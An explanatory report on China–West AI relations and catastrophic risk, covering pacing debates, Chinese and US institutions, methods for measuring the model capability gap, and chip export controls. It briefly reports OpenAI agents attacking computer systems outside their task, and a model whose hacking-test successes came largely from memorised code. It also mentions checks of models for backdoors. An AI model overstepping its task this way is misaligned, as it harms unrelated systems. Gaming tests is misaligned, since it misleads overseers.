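# China–West relations on AI and decisions about catastrophic AI risk

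## The countries, bodies and technical terms involved

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their governments compete over the technology but also talk to each other about its dangers. The gravest danger is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale through misuse, accident, war or misaligned systems (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). Western governments and companies face a handful of decisions about that risk, and almost every one depends on what they believe about China.

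The most disputed decision in late 2026 is whether to pace AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the best models grow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe. The plan starts with outside evaluators inside every company, then adds common limits among companies in democracies, and ends with coordination with authoritarian governments. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks the US must not lose its lead over China, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Amodei also wants to keep that lead, so both men need to know how close Chinese developers are and how much they would catch up if American developers slowed down. They might catch up less than expected, because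 AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China by leaving Chinese companies with less capable American models to learn from.

Regulation raises a similar question about its effect on the race with China. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety rules, called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him in an account of how industry figures have used China to argue against regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues against them, with a blogger's rough estimate of 1 or 2 percent for the effect of the rules that safety advocates actually want.

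Governments must also decide how far to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter limits. According to the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants to sell more chips to China. Both companies have a commercial interest in the decision, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants them as customers.

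The companies also largely decide whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and how much to spend on security. Withholding the weights achieves less if a Chinese developer will soon publish an equally capable model. Security spending depends on what Chinese rivals could gain by theft or copying. Amodei has backed stronger protection against both, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

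Another decision is whether to negotiate. After the US–China summits of May and September 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Whether to seek further agreement depends on what the Chinese government would want in return and whether it would keep its commitments.

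### The technical terms

A current AI model is a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output. Training is the process of setting the weights. A program feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Further rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks and for answering as its developer wants. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within months as more capable models appear.

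Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Developers need it to build an AI model, to run the model each time somebody uses it, and to do the experiments that lead to better methods. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between serving its customers and building its next model.

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese developers release their best models this way, though Anthropic saw signs in May 2026 that they had begun to keep their best models closed.

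Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any reasoning shown with them, and trains its own model to imitate both. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so keeping them private does not prevent distillation.

Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon. Developers use several at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious use afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering defence-in-depth. It also cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

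Publishing the weights removes most of those layers. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a downloaded copy keeps only the refusals it learned in training, and a user can remove those with further training. The 2026 edition of the same review, summarised in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

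Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for all AI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains that the new name covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI far more capable than any human. Bessent's "superintelligence" dialogue with China uses the administration's meaning, so it is about AI in general.

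### Five ways China bears on the risk

A Chinese developer could lose control of a model. Something similar happened in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks the damage was minimal only because the agents were not more capable. The same failure at a Chinese company could affect computers anywhere. How likely this is depends on how capable Chinese models are and how carefully their developers test and contain them, and very little on the Chinese government's intentions.

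Misuse of Chinese open-weight models is a separate danger because the person who does the harm need not be Chinese. A criminal group in a third country could download a model, remove its refusals and use it to break into a hospital's network or plan a biological attack. Assessing this danger requires knowing how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.

Rivalry with China can also weaken safety inside Western companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. Anthropic, itself an AI company, likewise says that closely matched competitors release models sooner and test them less, and that governments hesitate to stop them. If Western executives and officials believed that China was about to overtake the US, that belief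 would push them to cut corners whether or not it was correct.

War between the powers is another route to catastrophe. A race speeds up the automation of warfare, leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and makes each side unsure of the other's strength. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival merely to stop its AI programme, but they think a state might risk nuclear war to prevent the other from gaining a decisive advantage. They also expect a race to make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

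Finally, AI could make authoritarian rule last. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI may free the Chinese Communist Party from that dependence. This is a borderline case of "catastrophic AI risk", since some humans would still be in control. Power could also concentrate outside China. Kumari notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned against one person or company holding too much of it.

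People often use evidence about one of these dangers to settle an argument about another. In a passage on how a close race discourages caution, Anthropic cites tests in which Chinese models went along with dangerous requests far more often than American ones. Those results are evidence about misuse, but they do not establish that rivalry made the Chinese developers careless, and they are poor evidence on whether a developer could lose control of its model. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects to a different inference, from a lead in models to military domination, because it ignores factories, energy, alliances and logistics. The surveillance of Xinjiang is strong evidence that the Chinese government will use AI for repression, but weak evidence on whether it would honour an agreement about testing.

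The confusion matters in practice because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. If the United States developed AI as fast as it could, it might reduce the chance that China gets ahead but raise the chance of war or of an accident at an American company.

### Government bodies and developers in China

Many bodies are involved in Chinese AI policy. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan sorts them by what they do and warns that outsiders can see little of their disputes over authority.

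- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data. It has been the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI rules. For years it cared mostly about political content, and in the last two or so it has turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents as well.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy among the ministries and leads the drive to spread AI through the economy. The leadership never announced the coordinating role, and Sheehan cannot tell how well it works.
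- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) advises top leaders on where the science is heading and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles China's own export controls and other trade measures.

The foreign ministry speaks for China in international talks on AI, and the ministries of state security and public security deal with hacking and policing. Government bodies often act jointly. In May 2026, for example, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the first policy guidelines for AI agents, as Trivium China reported. The Communist Party holds the real power. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, the chief of staff to China's leader, Xi Jinping. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the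 Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no Chinese body has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and authority over them, and that Washington has much the same gap.

The developers include both start-ups and internet giants. DeepSeek, which became famous in early 2025, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, another start-up, makes its own family of models. Three internet giants also develop AI. Alibaba, the online retailer, has a chatbot app called Qwen that people can use to shop and order food, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users. Tencent runs messaging and games businesses.

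The field is much larger than these seven. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which joined them only in June 2026. Most are small by American standards. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The number of companies matters more for catastrophic risk than their revenue, because an accident could start in more places and any agreement would have to bind more companies.

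### Governments and companies in the West

No single body decides for "the West", and even within the US government, responsibility is split among departments. The Treasury leads the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already put Bessent in charge of, but it has little background in AI. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which ban sales of goods such as advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries or require a license for them. In June 2026 the government used the same legal powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, as Asia Society recounts.

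Commerce also houses the government's main team of model testers, still widely known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, its parent agency, gives the team's new official name and remit on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements and assesses adversaries' models, including for hidden backdoors. It has no power to stop a release. By November 2026 it had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump has meanwhile created a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, with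 Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Britain spends about eight times as much on the same job. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the science ministry, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their public release. The European Union relies on law. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. CAISI's remit includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so these allies may oppose each other over regulation. The Dutch government matters because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

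Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American AI developers. Meta, xAI and Amazon also build models, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips. Altman has said that he agrees with Amodei about pacing, which puts the heads of two of the three leading developers at odds with the US president. Bad relations between Anthropic and the White House have affected CAISI. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had once worked at Anthropic.

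## Measuring how far Chinese models are behind

People usually describe China's position in AI by the capability gap, which is how many months earlier the leading American models reached the level that the best Chinese models have now. Estimates for a single Chinese model can differ by six months, mainly because people use different tests. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's testing team, gives one of the clearest accounts of how to convert test scores into months.

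### From test scores to months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro with open weights in late April 2026. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI had tested the model on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers) covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table compares V4 Pro's scores with those of GPT-5.5, then the leading publicly released American model.

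| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
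| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |

CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders could have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used. The other seven benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on their questions.

A plain average of these scores would mislead, because three points on an easy exam mean something different from three points on a hard one. CAISI therefore borrows item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out from one set of exam results both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

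p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. It gives the five domains equal weight and splits each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. The eight-month figure is based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older ones.

A model's odds of solving a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI reports ability in points, and a 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the scale more exactly at 400 points for ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be 10^(460/400), or about 14, times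 those of V4 Pro. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61 percent of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time.

In the last step, CAISI takes the models from each country that beat all of that country's earlier ones, plots their ability against their release dates, and fits a straight line for each country. A Chinese model's lag is the time between the date when the American line reached the same ability and the model's release. For V4 Pro the lag is about eight months, which goes back to around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

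The choice of tests affects the estimated lag far more than statistical error does. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way on V4 Pro's ability, which equals about half a month of progress if American models gained roughly 460 points in those eight months.

### Why DeepSeek's figures implied two months

By DeepSeek's own published scores, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI and DeepSeek mostly agree about how well the model does on any one test, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. But DeepSeek's report left out the three tests at the top of the table, where V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points. On the other six tests, the average difference is 4 points.

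According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the leading models. This was a more modest assessment than V4's scores suggested.

It is fair to object that CAISI's answer depends heavily on those three tests. CAISI built two of them, and nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench. Because CAISI weights domains equally, ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine, counts as much as the three mathematics contests combined. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and it is part of the US government, which would like American AI to be ahead.

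CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. This rules out the worst suspicion, that it searched for tests on which DeepSeek did badly, but benchmarks chosen in advance can still be lopsided.

Better support comes from people who had no part in CAISI's choices. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared models on public tests and on private ones, whose questions are secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out after that analysis, was about seven months behind on one private test and a year behind on another. But on a new exam of office work, which GLM-5.2 could not have trained for, it beat OpenAI's flagship model, which was two months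 old.

So eight months was a reasonable estimate of how far V4 Pro was behind, and two months was too low. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months.

### Other measures in months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method much like CAISI's. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

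Epoch AI has published a lower figure for 2026, but it is for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. Between January and late May, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. People often use the two comparisons interchangeably because most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the gaps would differ if the best Chinese model were closed or the best open model were American.

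Over the same months, the open models were 8 points behind on the index. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take seven months rather than four. The four-month lag and the 8-point gap can both be right because the closed models had been improving faster than usual. The lag is the time since a closed model first matched the open model's score, and the gap is the difference between that score and the current leader's.

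Those two numbers measure different gaps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. The capability gap as usually defined is backward-looking. Somebody deciding how much time a lead gives needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast and much less certain.

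The analyst worked out both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. Comparing the trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. Looking forward, the analyst projected that the Chinese trend would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The margin of error on K3's score spanned more than 4 points, or nearly four months of progress at the usual rate.

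Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, misreports an Epoch AI finding. It credits Epoch AI with finding a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The number matches the one Barry reported for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but he measured only cyber skills, against closed models from six or seven months earlier, so it is poor evidence for the overall gap. The Tom's Hardware article also gives a figure of nine months, which is a projection of what could happen if China's access to chips and to American models' outputs is restricted further.

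### Why 3 percent and seven months can both be true

Other published figures make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May. Axios based the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on Kimi K3's rank on a public leaderboard, including first place for building web pages.

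The percentage gap between two models' scores doesn't show what share of the distance the weaker model still has to cover. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days apart in December 2025, scored 152.0 and 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. The difference is 7.4 points, or 5 percent of the American model's score. At 14 points a year, that is a little over six months of progress. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, the models would be no different and the gap would still be about six months of progress, but it would shrink to 0.6 percent of the American model's score.

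Tests scored from 0 to 100 have a different problem. Once the leading models score 96 percent on a mathematics contest, a better model can score only slightly higher, so each such test included in an average narrows the gap between models. Someone who used only the six easier tests in CAISI's table could report a 4-point gap.

A percentage difference in scores doesn't even show which of two gaps is longer in time. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on an average of tests, yet an American model as good as GLM-5.2 had existed for only four months. Those scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm and the source of many of the gaps reported in the news. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60, while CAISI placed the same two models 460 points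 apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matched V4 Pro to the earliest closed model with an equal score on the index and found a lag of 2.2 months.

In late October, Artificial Analysis moved 60 percent of its index's weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers and added more long practical tasks. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12. The version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the new list scored 32, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, only weeks after the release of V4.1 Flash had prompted the 3 percent headline.

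By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap widened mostly because of one strong American release. The current version of the index averages four equally weighted categories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Older models were scored on different tests, so the 18-point gap can't be converted into months. The firm has launched a separate Progress Index to compare models from different years.

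### What pushes the estimates up or down

American companies have stronger models than the public can use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected outsiders got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of almost the same ability, in June. A Chinese model that matched them would be three and a half months further behind if you counted from February rather than June. The choice of date has little effect so far on the backward-looking gap, since K3 matched neither model, but it matters a great deal for judging who is ahead inside the laboratories. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi accepted a lag of four to seven months only if you count from public release and ignore the Mythos class. Chinese developers may hold models back too, though scaling01 thinks American companies test for longer before release, which could add about a month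 to the true gap.

Contamination also makes Chinese models look closer than they are. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so that the model can partly remember the answers instead of working them out. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular examined GLM-5.3's successful runs on a hacking test and found that memorised code had contributed to about 80 percent of them. Irregular saw the same thing in closed models. Developers can also tune a model to a test without copying any answers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes companies buying training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind, and calls this standard practice across much of the industry. American scores are therefore inflated too, and only the difference in inflation distorts the gap.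 Tveit Ihle's comparison suggests that this difference makes the gap look about four months shorter.

Under-elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best work out of it, causes an error in the other direction. Testers know the American models well and may run a Chinese model with the wrong instructions or tools. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute did not tune open models for its cyber tests in July and warned that the results might slightly understate their abilities. A determined user, or the developer itself, would put in more effort than a tester with a deadline. The known effects are small, so under-elicitation probably offsets only part of the other two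 errors.

The gap also depends on the skill. In tests by CAISI (2025), an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, scored 93 percent on a mathematics contest where GPT-5 scored 92, but 40 percent on a hacking test where GPT-5 scored 73.5. In July, Kimi K3 ranked first in the world at building web pages but trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on hard mathematics. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was far worse at hacking than the best American models, though it estimated overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. In October, K3.1 Pro came first on a test of command-line work, with 67 percent, but scored 37 percent on difficult academic questions where Opus 5.5 scored 68.

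Which gap matters therefore depends on the decision. The AI Security Institute treats the gap in cyber abilities between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. How well a Chinese model writes web pages is irrelevant for that purpose. For someone worried that China will automate AI research first, the relevant abilities are programming and experimental work, and unreleased models matter too.

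### How to state a gap

A figure for the gap is useful only if readers can tell what it measures and when it will be out of date. The following steps are enough for most purposes.

1. Name the Chinese model, its release date and the date of the assessment. A gap measured at release grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears.
2. Choose the skill that the decision depends on. Use a general index only if the decision is about general ability.
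3. Take at least two measures from different testers, and make sure that one relies on private tests. Ignore percentage gaps unless you can convert them into time.
4. For each measure, find the American models just above and just below the Chinese one and count the months back to each. Then read the lag off the American trend line as well. If the answers differ, keep both.
5. Widen the range for the errors you cannot measure. Move the central figure only where there is evidence of size, as there is for the difference between public and private tests.
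6. Say whether the figure covers released models only, and give any forward-looking estimate separately.

For general ability in early December 2026, these steps give a gap of about seven months between publicly released models, with a plausible range of five to ten. The low end comes from Kimi K3's position on Epoch AI's index in July, and the high end from Tveit Ihle's private tests. Seven months is a judgement between the two, close to Epoch AI's long-run average and to CAISI's figure of six months for GLM-5.2. Nobody has yet published a lag in months for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index. Such a measurement should replace this estimate, which will also need revising after the next major release from either country.

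## Judging what chip export controls achieve

Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the American frontier with far less compute than their American rivals. This shortage is largely due to export controls, which the US government has repeatedly tightened, and sometimes loosened, since October 2022. The controls have clearly reduced the number of good AI chips that China can make or buy. It is harder to judge whether they also reduce catastrophic risk, because that depends on what Western developers do with a longer lead and how the Chinese government reacts.

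### Where China's chip supply is weakest

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that stores data and passes it to the logic die very fast. A packaging plant joins the two side by side on a base of dense wiring.

Chip design holds China back least, since Huawei designs capable AI chips, the Ascend series. Manufacturing the logic dies is harder. Nvidia uses the Taiwanese company TSMC, while Huawei depends increasingly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced machines, which print the circuits in the best factories, out of China. SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113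 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million.

A less mature process also lowers the yield, the share of dies that work. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Huawei's 910C chip had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many reportedly from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei switched to two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, probably to improve the yield. With a defect density that leaves half of the larger dies working, the model gives a yield of about two-thirds for the smaller ones. Outsiders don't know SMIC's real yield, so anyone forecasting Ascend output has to assume one.

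HBM is probably a tighter limit than logic dies at the moment, though. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which Ascend chips would need 20,000 at most. US rules bar the big foreign makers of HBM (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) from selling it to China, and Chinese factories are only starting to make it.

A developer can avoid all these problems by renting servers abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model there on about 300 rented servers and bring it home.

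### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 controls required licences to sell advanced chips to China and covered supercomputers and chipmaking. The Commerce Department revised them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and a companion rule on chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

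Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before the US began requiring licences for it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

Much the same happened with the stronger H200. In January 2026 the US agreed to consider licences case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) included independent testing of every shipment and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold in the US. Chinese customers placed orders, but their government told them to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while the US insisted that the chips stay in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes the resulting deadlock at customs. In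 April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips, since they bought more than a million of its graphics cards this year, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the limits.

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting the best chips abroad. The US government moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, temporarily resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for suspected chip diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and has two main parts.

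Under the first, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the processing performance of data centres that share workloads, and that it covers chips already installed if their owner later starts serving Chinese customers. Operators who were already serving them need a licence by 17 February 2027. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

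The second part requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US considers likely routes for diversion. Shipments to companies with headquarters or a parent company in the US are exempt if the supplier reports them each month.

### How much compute China has

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make about 5.9 million chips, each far more powerful. Huawei's chips would have the combined processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much processing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American output, which David Feith cited in testimony in favour of controls.

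The memory in those 1.5 million chips shows how little of this output China could sustain alone.

| Chip | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower substitute for HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI assumes the stockpile runs out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume, and that Huawei did not say who made its supply.

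The chips are also weak for their price. The 950DT, Huawei's best, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT cost $20,000 and found that Nvidia's B300 gave 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar. But by September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), which cites Reuters. At that price the B300's advantage is about sixfold. The controls explain only part of the price increase, since HBM is scarce worldwide.

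Smuggling has made up for a good deal of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The estimate combines two methods. The first takes the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle, which gives about 700,000. The 90 percent range for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

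Enforcement can reduce the flow of chips to China through other countries. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, when the world total was about 20 million. The rented share is growing. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expects this share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and, before the new rule, expected it to reach a third by the end of 2027.

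### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

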